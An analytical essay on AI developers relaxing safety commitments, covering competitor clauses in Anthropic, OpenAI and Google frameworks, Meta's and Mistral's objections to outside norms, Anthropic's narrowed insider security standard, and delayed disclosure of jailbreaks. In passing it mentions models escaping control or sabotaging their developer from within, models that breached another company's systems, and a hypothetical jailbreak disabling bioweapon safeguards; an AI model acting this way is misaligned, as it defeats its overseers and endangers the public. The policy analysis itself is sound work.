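American courts have divided over the penalty. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation separately. In August a federal court in California struck down one of them. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found that the designation violated the statute and was an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

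On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority held this second statute covers risks even from a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

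If a government may exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term but not for talking about the refusal, the supplier can dissent openly without losing anything more. If the government can also punish it for talking, the supplier has a reason to resist quietly, and the public may never learn what the government asked for.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The theologians told the court that the company's position conformed with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with President Trump supported the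 Pentagon and cited Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

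## The argument that rivals' conduct releases a developer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both prepared a defence for loosening safety rules that has little to do with protest. A developer that uses it may accept that a rule is good and be glad to see every company follow it, but it argues that following the rule alone is useless or even harmful. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals are building or releasing dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, or soon will be.
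2. If one developer holds back alone, the total risk barely falls.
3. A developer that holds back falls behind, and so loses much of its ability to do safety research and to influence governments and other companies.
4. Holding back alone therefore makes the world less safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but one careful developer achieves little. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and the cautious ones could no longer do the research that makes AI safer. It says only that this "could" leave the world less safe. In July 2026 the company still wrote that this situation had not arisen, but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science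 officer, defended the policy change to the press on the same grounds. PC Gamer summarized the reasoning in a headline that called a pause "basically pointless when everybody else is blazing ahead".

Rivals' conduct can release a developer from a commitment only if the commitment allows for it. A landlord who has promised his tenants fire doors still owes them the doors if the landlord next door doesn't install any. He would be released if he had promised the doors only for as long as his neighbour provided them too. A developer whose commitment has no such condition can still cite its rivals' conduct as a reason for breaking it, but the commitment remains binding. If the developer breaks it, it owes notice and amends to the people who relied on it.

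### What the clauses allow

Anthropic used to keep its competitor clause in a footnote. In version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025), the footnote belonged to section 7.1.7, on policy changes. OpenAI announced its own clause the following month in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table compares both with Anthropic's text of July 2026.

| | Anthropic, March 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
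|---|---|---|---|
| Role of rivals | The company may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones and so poses a serious risk to the world. | The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. | The company must delay a highly capable model only if no rival is close to having one, or if every rival that is close can show that it is safe. |
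| Evidence | The clause sets no standard. | The company must "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed. | The duty to delay needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals. |
| Added risk | The clause assumes that it would be small. | The company must find no meaningful increase in overall risk. | The company must explain any comparison with rivals that it uses to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high. |
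| Minimum | None | Safeguards must stay "more protective". | The company keeps at least its ASL-3 protections. |
| Publicity | The company acknowledges the overall risk, including its own share, and presses the US government to regulate. | The company acknowledges the adjustment. | The company acknowledges significant absolute risk and describes its efforts to bring about regulation. |

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a system, so OpenAI may follow a careless developer but may not go first. Anthropic's old clause also applied when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Anthropic could therefore have lowered its safeguards based on a forecast, before the rival had a dangerous model.

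OpenAI also has to assess how much risk its adjustment would add. Anthropic assumed the answer in its footnote, where it said it might lower its safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's, though its announcement doesn't say. Anthropic's old clause set no minimum, but OpenAI's minimum falls whenever the rival's safeguards get weaker, so it offers little protection if the rival is very careless.

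The newer Anthropic text reverses the burden of proof, because the company now has to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or safe. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. When nobody knows how careful a rival is, Anthropic may now go ahead, whereas the old text required it to keep its safeguards in place. One careless competitor is also enough to remove the duty to delay, even if every other company is careful.

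Anthropic also added a duty to do more when a competitor does better. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff who decide whether a model is safe enough to release may consider how capable other public models are and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if a similarly capable model has few protections, releasing its own probably adds little marginal risk. It may also accept security for its model weights that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google can do all this without invoking an exception. A rival's weak protections lower the risk that Google assigns to its own model, which then passes under the normal rule.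 The passages that permit this do not require Google to tell the public when it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards.

OpenAI's clause may not last. In May 2026 the company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But in August it said it was rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new framework among its items from 7 October to 9 November, so it is unclear whether the rewrite will keep, tighten or drop the clause.

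### Five developers who each add a little

Suppose five developers each have a model that adds one percentage point to the coming year's chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people. Together the models add five points, or about 4.9 if the risks are independent. Each developer could remove its own point with an expensive safeguard, but its policy lets it skip the safeguard if its model would add only a small amount to the risk that others have created.

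Suppose five developers would each add one point of risk by skipping a safeguard, and each may skip it if the increase is "small", meaning no more than a quarter of the risk from the other four. Each developer expects four points of risk from the others, so its own point would raise the total by exactly a quarter. All five therefore pass the test and skip the safeguard, creating five points of risk that each attributes mostly to the others.

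The result depends on whether developers may count the risks they expect their rivals to create. If all five start with the safeguard in place and may count only existing risks, the first to drop it fails the test because it raises the risk from zero to one point. If developers dropped it anyway, the second would double the risk, the third would raise it by half and the fourth by a third, so they would fail too. Only the fifth, which would raise it by a quarter, would pass. But if developers may count expected risks, all five can pass on the first day, and their forecasts then come true because everyone acted on them. A clause like OpenAI's, which requires an actual release, is safer in this respect than Anthropic's old wording.

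A fixed limit would be even worse. If the rule let each developer add up to one point, every developer would pass, regardless of their order or number. OpenAI has not given a figure for a "meaningful" increase, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of test it would apply.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the underlying mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that they all still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts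 that together do great harm, even if nobody can perceive the effects of that act alone.

The five developers have less of an excuse than the torturers. Each adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, which amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. That number seems small only in comparison with the 400,000 expected deaths for which the other four are together responsible.

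But Parfit also gave an example that helps the developers. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place. Parfit thought you should save the ten, because the miners will live either way. It would be a mistake to stay because a quarter of a hundred lives is more than ten, since what matters is the difference you make, given what others will do.

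Anthropic's argument also depends on what others will do. Unlike a torturer who stops pressing his button, a developer that stops may cause its rivals to do more harm. The torturer example therefore refutes the claim that a small addition is harmless, but not the claim that stopping would backfire.

### When one developer's restraint makes a difference

One developer's restraint can remove a fifth of the danger, as in the example, or none of it, depending on the kind of risk.

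Suppose the danger comes from a terrorist who needs instructions that any of the five models could give. If one developer protects its model while a rival leaves an equally useful one unprotected, he can still get the instructions. The second premise is then true. If all five developers leave their models unprotected, they are all still involved in the harm, much as two people who shoot a man at the same moment have together killed him even if either bullet would have been enough. But a developer that cannot persuade the others to protect their models prevents little harm by protecting its own.

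Now suppose the danger comes from the models themselves, any of which might escape its developer's control and attack computer networks. A rival's carelessness does not make a developer's own model less likely to escape. Each model adds its own risk, which its developer can avoid by holding back.

Google's framework roughly follows this distinction. It lists rivals' weaker protections among the things staff may consider before a release when the risk is misuse by outsiders, but not when the risk is that a model will act against its developers' wishes or speed up AI research. For both kinds of risk, however, Google compares its security for model weights with that of other developers. This is harder to defend, because a thief who steals a second model may gain something he couldn't get from the first.

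A terrorist who already has a weak model may still benefit from a better one, so a rival's carelessness excuses a developer only up to the level of capability the rival has already made available. Neither OpenAI's clause, as announced, nor Anthropic's old footnote included this limit. OpenAI's test of overall risk could account for the added risk from a more capable model if OpenAI applied it strictly.

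### Whether falling behind would do more harm

Even if restraint removes some risk directly, it could still do harm by weakening a developer that was making its rivals safer. In the five-developer example, if one developer stops, its own point of risk disappears and four points remain. Suppose each of the four rivals then becomes more dangerous by *x* points, because the developer's research and example are gone and its former customers use other models. The total is now 4 + 4*x*, which is more than the original five only if *x* is greater than a quarter of a point. Stopping would therefore raise total risk only if the developer's presence at the frontier had been cutting each rival's risk by more than a fifth, since a cut from 1.25 points to one is exactly a fifth.

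If the developer's own model adds no separate risk, as in the case of the terrorist, any loss of influence makes stopping the worse choice. The competition argument is therefore far more convincing for some dangers than for others. Anthropic's policy makes the argument in general terms and does not estimate how much safer Anthropic's presence makes other companies.

The premise about influence can be partly tested, and some evidence supports it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of safety framework, that 11 others followed, and that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This suggests that a leading developer can change what others do. It is weaker evidence that the developer has to keep up in the race, because the others were following its example of a strict policy. Some of the 11 may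 also have written their frameworks because governments asked for them at Seoul.

A developer that claims it needs to stay at the frontier could say in advance what it expects to lose by leaving. It could later list safety results that required its newest model and say whether rivals used them. It could also record which of its policy proposals officials adopted, and whether outside researchers were making similar discoveries with older models. If much of its useful work did not depend on having the best model, the case against a pause would be weaker. Anthropic has committed to something similar. When one of its Risk Reports relies on marginal risk, the report must cover the benefits of continuing, including benefits to safety research and policy. But a report could satisfy that wording by asserting the benefits without evidence.

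If other companies copy Anthropic's safeguards, they may also copy its exceptions, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use its change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company that counts its good influence on others as a benefit of staying in the race must also count this risk.

What a developer loses through restraint also depends on how far the restraint goes. A company can often hold back a release while its researchers go on studying the model, or sell a less capable version to pay for their work. OpenAI's new monitoring, another intermediate step, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is a serious expense, but much less drastic than dropping out of the race. Anthropic can fairly reply that its argument concerns safeguards too demanding for one company,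 such as protection against the most capable state hackers. In those cases, a developer may have to choose between stopping and going ahead without the safeguards.

### Leaders and followers

A developer's position in the race affects the two premises in opposite ways. A follower releasing a model no better than its rivals' adds little new danger, but it has less influence to lose by waiting. The leader has more influence at stake, but its model gives people abilities they could not get elsewhere, so it cannot call the added risk small. A developer therefore needs to be careful about claiming both a follower's low marginal risk and a leader's influence. The two premises are most plausible together when several developers are about level.

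A leader that is six months ahead and needs three months to finish a safeguard can also wait and still be in front. Anthropic's policy accounts for this, but only when the lead is so large that there is clear evidence no competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model. The policy doesn't specify how many months count as "soon". A company six months ahead might decide that its rivals would catch up soon and that it need not wait, although a three-month pause would use up only half its lead.

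Anthropic can reasonably answer that it cannot see inside other laboratories, that a company that thinks it is six months ahead may discover it was two months behind, and that several rivals might release at once. But uncertainty about a lead is a reason to pause for a shorter time and then reassess, and it does not justify treating a probable lead as no lead. The policy allows such a pause, since Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but Anthropic has not promised one.

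Developers plan training and safeguards months ahead, so one that could not react until a rival's model was on sale might lose a year. Anthropic's old clause accounted for this risk. A compromise would let a developer prepare on the basis of a forecast, for instance by training a model in secure conditions, but lower the safeguards on a release only after the rival had acted.

### Who decides that a rival is unsafe

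Under all of these texts, the developer that would benefit from the exception decides whether it applies. That developer also knows much more about itself than about its rivals. Suppose one company protects its model with a weak filter and a secret monitoring system, but has publicly described only the filter. A rival may honestly conclude that the company lacks comparable safeguards and lower its own. If the company reasons the same way about the rival, both will lower their safeguards in response to a danger that neither had created.

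Williams and Freund saw a related problem with keeping a pause pledge and using its competitor clause to avoid pausing. A company that wanted to release a model would have an incentive to argue that the added risk was small, "even when it wasn't". They thought it better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly. But Anthropic still has an incentive to understate the added risk, because it can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals. Mowshowitz complains that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

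Anthropic has introduced a check on this argument. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report, but if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This puts the decision before people who are less involved in the product, but it does not give them better information about the competitor. The company also decides what counts as a major role.

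Those who would let a developer judge for itself whether its rivals' conduct releases it can argue that no authority has the power to inspect every developer and compare them. But Anthropic thinks that third parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, and that auditors or standards bodies might do so in the meantime. Comparing developers' safeguards, as a competitor clause requires, is a narrower task. AISI already tests models from several companies, and could say confidentially whether one developer's safeguards were clearly weaker than another's. A rival that thought others had misjudged it could also publish more about its safeguards, which would be a good effect of such clauses.

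An outside judge would also not assume that the first premise will always hold. Anthropic wrote its new policy for a future in which rivals would continue development. In August 2026, after its models had breached another company's systems, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding off on its largest planned run. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. These pauses show that a leading developer sometimes holds back without waiting for the others. But they followed serious security failures, so they are not good evidence that OpenAI would stop merely because a model had crossed a threshold.

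### The least careful developer

Unconditional restraint may reward the least careful company. Suppose that four of the five developers are known to pause whenever their safeguards are not ready. The fifth can ignore safety, take their customers, and use the money to hire their researchers and build the next model. The more reliably the four pause, the more the fifth gains from being careless. If the fifth ends up controlling the most powerful systems, the other four will have made the outcome worse by keeping their promises.

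This is a good objection to a pledge that ignores what others do. A competitor clause can discourage carelessness, because a company that expects its rivals to match it has less to gain by cutting a safeguard. That works only if the careless company values its advantage over rivals more than it values saving the cost of the safeguard. Otherwise, the clause removes protections from four more models and leaves the careless company's model as dangerous as it was.

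Careful developers can respond to a careless one in other ways. They can publish evidence of the danger, refuse to share research or computing power with it, and ask governments to intervene. They can also continue research and delay only the release. A developer that believes the competition argument has a particular reason to want a law that binds everyone, because it could then be careful without falling behind. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning required, though they acknowledged the difficult political climate.

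OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its September pause, citing the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards that would let developers be cautious without falling behind. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for developers to agree on measures of progress.

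OpenAI also wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Read literally, that sentence has no exception for rivals, so it is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements when a rival releases something dangerous, unless the clause excludes systems that people could not control. OpenAI could make that exclusion explicit in the promised rewrite.

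### A version that survives

Suppose a rival has released a model that answers a certain kind of chemistry question, and anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. Another developer blocks the same questions, which annoys students and no longer keeps the answers from anyone. The developer can reasonably remove the block if its own model gives no better answers than the rival's.

The argument works here because outsiders can check what the rival did and the safeguard has lost its purpose. It also withstands Parfit's objection, because the total harm would still be small if every other developer removed the same block for the same reason. A developer relying on marginal risk should always calculate the total harm from everyone who could use the same excuse, not only the harm it would add itself. It should also announce the change, keep every safeguard that still does some good, and restore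 the block if its next model could give better answers.

To justify going ahead when it would otherwise have paused, a developer would have to show that a rival is ahead or close behind, and that an independent body agrees the rival's safeguards are worse. It would also have to identify the safety work it expects to lose by pausing, give reasons to think that loss would outweigh the danger from its own model, and explain why a short delay or a limited release would not be enough. Even then, the argument would cover only that model and that rival. If the leading developers accepted thresholds like the ones OpenAI proposed in November, and outsiders could verify that they were keeping to them, a company that had dropped its pause pledge because of competitors would have no remaining reason to go without one.

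## Claims that the norm is mistaken, impossible or outweighed

Some reasons for departing from a safety rule would apply even if a developer had no rivals. The developer may think that the rule requires the wrong thing, that nobody could comply with it, or that following a good rule would do harm in one unusual case. Each claim needs different evidence, and a company that can support one may end up asserting another.

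### Meta and the European code

On 18 July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on developers whether or not they sign. The code, which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, offers them one way to show that they are meeting those duties.

*Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports three objections to the code from Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer. He said that it created legal uncertainties for developers, that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that this over-reach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that want to build on it.

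According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that refuses to sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office, which enforces these rules, will know less about how the company works. Companies that sign may withdraw at any time.

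That right to withdraw weakens Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty, since a signatory that disliked how officials read the code could leave. His point about scope is stronger. A voluntary code can go beyond the law without wronging anyone, but only if companies are free to decline it. The law firm William Fry argued in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code had become close to a baseline for proving compliance. Mätzler, who represents AI developers in their dealings with the AI Office, reached a similar conclusion in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He inferred from those requests, sent in August 2026, that the office expected developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the office measures every company against the code, a company that refuses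 to sign cannot easily avoid the measures that go beyond the law.

But Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, and critics disagree about what is wrong with the code. For example, signatories promise that the programs they use to collect text from the web will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what such programs may visit. Rights-holders complain that this gives them too little control, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). A company that thinks the code is too demanding therefore needs to show which measures are excessive.

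Meta also had the less drastic option of signing only part of the code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that Meta refused even after the Commission had said companies could opt out of individual chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta could have done the same if its quarrel was with the copyright rules.

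Other companies shared Meta's worry about slowing AI down and signed the code anyway. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the company remained concerned that the Act and the code would slow Europe's development and use of AI. The French developer Mistral signed too, though The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that it had asked for a two-year delay to the Act. These decisions suggest that the worry about speed alone did not justify refusing, though they don't prove Meta wrong.

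Meta's refusal was open, broke no promise and left its legal duties in place, so it needed little justification. But it offered little substance as a criticism of a safety norm. Meta's objection was policy-based in Dworkin's sense, and such objections are meant to persuade people. If Meta had published the comparison that the Commission asks for, outsiders could have seen which measures it rejected and what it proposed instead.

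### Mistral and open-weight models

Mistral objects to a different norm, the standards outsiders use to grade developers. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, gave Mistral a failing grade in its AI Safety Index. Mistral replied that the index penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add whatever controls they need. It also said that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them.

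This argument has some merit. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can add its own filter, and a scorecard that gave credit only for the developer's filter would not count it. Open models from reputable developers may also keep people away from worse ones. In a working draft on AI security policy, the security engineer ekr (2026) writes that it is critical to have both hosted and open-weight models from trusted providers, because they reduce the risk from malicious models.

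Anyone who is free to add a safeguard to a model with public weights is also free to remove one. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its May 2025 policy that it might be "difficult or impossible" for such a model to pass the policy's tests against misuse. Mistral could argue that these tests were designed for companies that keep their models on their own servers. But the tests measure whether a determined person can get dangerous help from a model, which matters just as much to the victims when the model is open. If an open model fails because it would give that help, the result is correct.

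The index's seven reviewers used 37 indicators and relied largely on companies' public policies, research and reporting. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety policy or answer a questionnaire, and Mistral did not respond to the institute's survey. Mistral's objection may justify changing some of the indicators, but it does not account for the whole grade. Mistral would have a better defence if it argued that its models are not capable enough to be dangerous in this way. It would need to test them before release and publish the results, which an open-weight developer can do as easily as any other.

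### Anthropic's security standard

A company sometimes decides that one of its rules is mistaken just before the rule would apply. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard specifies which attackers must be unable to steal a model's weights. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a foreign state was involved.

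Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Its standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it, along with criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. In its version history, Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

Anthropic argued that the two threats behind the standard did not call for this protection. The first was that a model might help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic worried that large numbers of people would get hold of an unguarded model, and it thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The second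 threat came from models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic said the danger there was mostly that the model would sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the launch. He suspected that the new exclusion might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff, and the company had not said how many. He also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by hacking an employee's account. He was fairly sympathetic to the argument about weapons, although he thought thieves might take a model for its commercial value and then let it spread. He found the argument about AI research much weaker, since a less careful developer could steal such a model and use it to speed up its own work.

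Anthropic's own policy supports him on that last point. It still required ASL-3 security, which is meant to prevent theft, for any model that could replace a junior researcher. That requirement made little sense if theft hardly mattered at that level, and if theft did matter, Anthropic needed a better reason for leaving out the people best placed to steal the model.

Greenblatt also objected to the timing, asking why Anthropic changed the standard when it did if its security already met the old one. He acknowledged that the company might have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, but outsiders had no way to check. He did not think the risk from Opus 4 itself was very large.

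One reply to Greenblatt was that people often understand a danger properly only when it is close. An honest company may then discover that its old rule was too strict, and if it relaxes the rule, it will seem to have done so for convenience. Greenblatt accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes weaken a rule late, but he still thought people should regard this as somewhat bad by default, because nobody else has time to study the change and respond.

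Anthropic deserves some credit for caution at the same launch. Lovely (2025) reports in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and that it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step. Anthropic also published its reason for narrowing the standard. That reason may well have been right about weapons, but a company that changes a rule eight days before it first applies should explain why the change could not have come earlier or waited, and Anthropic's changelog explains neither.

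### Safeguards that one company cannot build

A principle usually associated with Immanuel Kant holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Anthropic relied on a version of it when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. The company had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but doubted that it could do the same at higher levels.

As an illustration, Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, whose highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would "likely require assistance from the national security community". This is good evidence that one company cannot meet SL5 soon, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic's old policy would have required, because the policy left most of its higher levels undefined. It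 required protection against theft by states once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, and mentioned only that stricter protection might be necessary.

Even if a promised safeguard is impossible to build, it does not follow that the developer may proceed without it. Suppose a ferry company promises not to sail in winter unless it has lifeboats for every passenger. If no shipyard can supply the boats, nobody can blame the company for lacking them, but it can still keep its promise by staying in port. Anthropic's old pledge had the same structure, since the company could keep it either by having the safeguards or by pausing. When one of two ways to keep a promise becomes impossible, the duty to use the other remains, so a developer that cannot build the safeguards must still pause.

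The old policy even described how to stop. If Anthropic could not protect a model adequately, it would withdraw it from customers and offer a weaker one in its place. If it could not store the weights safely, it would delete them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. The company could have done all of this while still selling its less capable models.

A defender might say that a company can stop only in the sense that a shopkeeper can always close his shop, and that nobody should demand that it ruin itself over a requirement it cannot meet. This is an argument about the consequences of stopping, so the company should show what it would lose and what the public would gain or lose. If the main harm is that careless rivals would take the lead, the company is making the argument from competition, and claiming impossibility does not strengthen that argument.

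Impossibility does release a developer from the duty to hold back in one situation: when it has already published a model's weights and cannot recall them. It can still warn people, help them defend themselves and withhold its next model. Because developers of open-weight models cannot stop later, they have more reason to be careful before release.

It also matters whether the developer foresaw the difficulty. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be cooperating by then. Yet its May 2025 policy called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The two statements are compatible if the planning included government help, but few readers would have guessed that. A company that foresees an obstacle when it makes a pledge should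 disclose it there, because it cannot later present the obstacle as a surprise.

RAND's wording also leaves other duties in place. A standard that is "currently" not possible to meet may become possible in a few years, and a company can work towards that. Anthropic launched what it calls moonshot research projects on information security in spring 2026. Williams and Freund note that falling short of such goals would, in Anthropic's own words, "reflect poorly" on the company. Such research is a sensible response to an impossible standard, but it does not replace the missing protection in the meantime.

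### Tests that give no clear answer

Anthropic's second difficulty was that its quick biology tests no longer showed whether a model was dangerous, which left some models in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

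This did not make the old rule impossible to follow, because the rule covered this situation. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, as it did with Opus 4.

Ambiguity can make a rule very burdensome. Acting as though a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold meant adding filters and tighter security, which Anthropic could manage. At a higher level, where the company might be unable to build the safeguards, the same precaution would mean stopping work on a model that could be harmless. If every study finishes too late to settle the question, the pause might continue indefinitely.

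That is a serious argument, best understood as a claim that the rule was mistaken because it would demand too much on too little evidence. Those who favour the old rule can reply that the uncertainty arose because developers built models faster than anyone could test them, and that slowing down would give the studies time to catch up. The disagreement is then over whether the company should have to wait or the public should be exposed to a model that may be dangerous. As a compromise, a developer could pause for a fixed period tied to a particular study, then publish what it has learned and decide again.

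Anthropic considered defining its higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which would have formally kept its pledge but been less honest than openly departing from it. It decided against this because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

### A disclosure that would help attackers

A developer may accept that a rule is sound and that it could comply, but argue that complying in this case would do more harm than good. Anthropic gave a mild example in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its safety policy. It admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and said the extra time had made the tests better. That excuse is believable, because the deadline existed to ensure good testing. The company also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which the extra time does not excuse.

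Secrecy raises harder cases. A developer might promise to publish, with every new model, a full account of how testers attacked its safeguards and which attacks worked. A week before a release, a tester finds a short piece of text that switches off the new model's protections against helping with biological weapons. The text also works on the developer's older models, which millions of people already use, and on two rivals' models. The companies will need about two months to fix the problem. The developer postpones its release and publishes a report that omits the method, although its promise contained no exception for dangerous details.

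The developer broke its promise to publish in full, but this was the more cautious choice, because full publication would have given every reader a way to get help with a weapon. The promise was meant to let outsiders judge the risk, and keeping it would have increased that risk. A person who ranked companies only by how strictly they followed their commitments would rank this one below a company that published everything on time.

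Silence can also protect the developer by hiding an embarrassing failure, so that customers go on trusting a weak product and the company is under less pressure to fix it. Attackers may find the method anyway. These are good reasons to withhold as little as possible, and only temporarily. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on established practice in cybersecurity to argue that developers should tell policymakers about such weaknesses, and tell users and the wider public when it is safe. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details.

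In the imagined case, the developer should therefore give the full method to the two rivals and to government testers at once. It should also tell the public immediately that a serious weakness exists, which models it affects, what the report omits and when it expects to publish the rest. The departure from its commitment is then open even though the method is secret. The developer must also deal with the danger itself, which means restricting the older models if it cannot protect them another way. If it released the new model on schedule and kept quiet about the flaw, it would expose people to a risk only it knew about and could no longer claim to be acting out of caution.

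A developer can usually disclose a great deal without helping attackers. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous, but still published a 244-page safety report, or system card. A company that withholds an entire report because one page is dangerous would have trouble explaining why it could not publish the rest.

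Outsiders cannot check whether a secret is dangerous without seeing it, so an independent reviewer should see it on their behalf. Anthropic's current policy provides, in some circumstances, for outside reviewers to read its Risk Reports with few or no redactions. Its possible grounds for redaction include public safety, intellectual property, privacy and legal compliance. A developer that removes a passage should say which of these applies, because readers will otherwise assume that it is keeping information from terrorists, even though it may be withholding it from competitors.

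### Testing whether the reason is sincere

To help judge whether a company believes the reason it gives, one can ask whether it would still give that reason if following the norm had no downside for the company, and whether it would accept the same reason from a rival.

Some developers openly give cost as their reason, as when a small developer says it cannot afford an audit. The first question does not count against that developer, because it has been honest about its motive. The question is meant to identify companies that cite principle or public safety but would lose interest in the argument if the rule cost nothing to follow.

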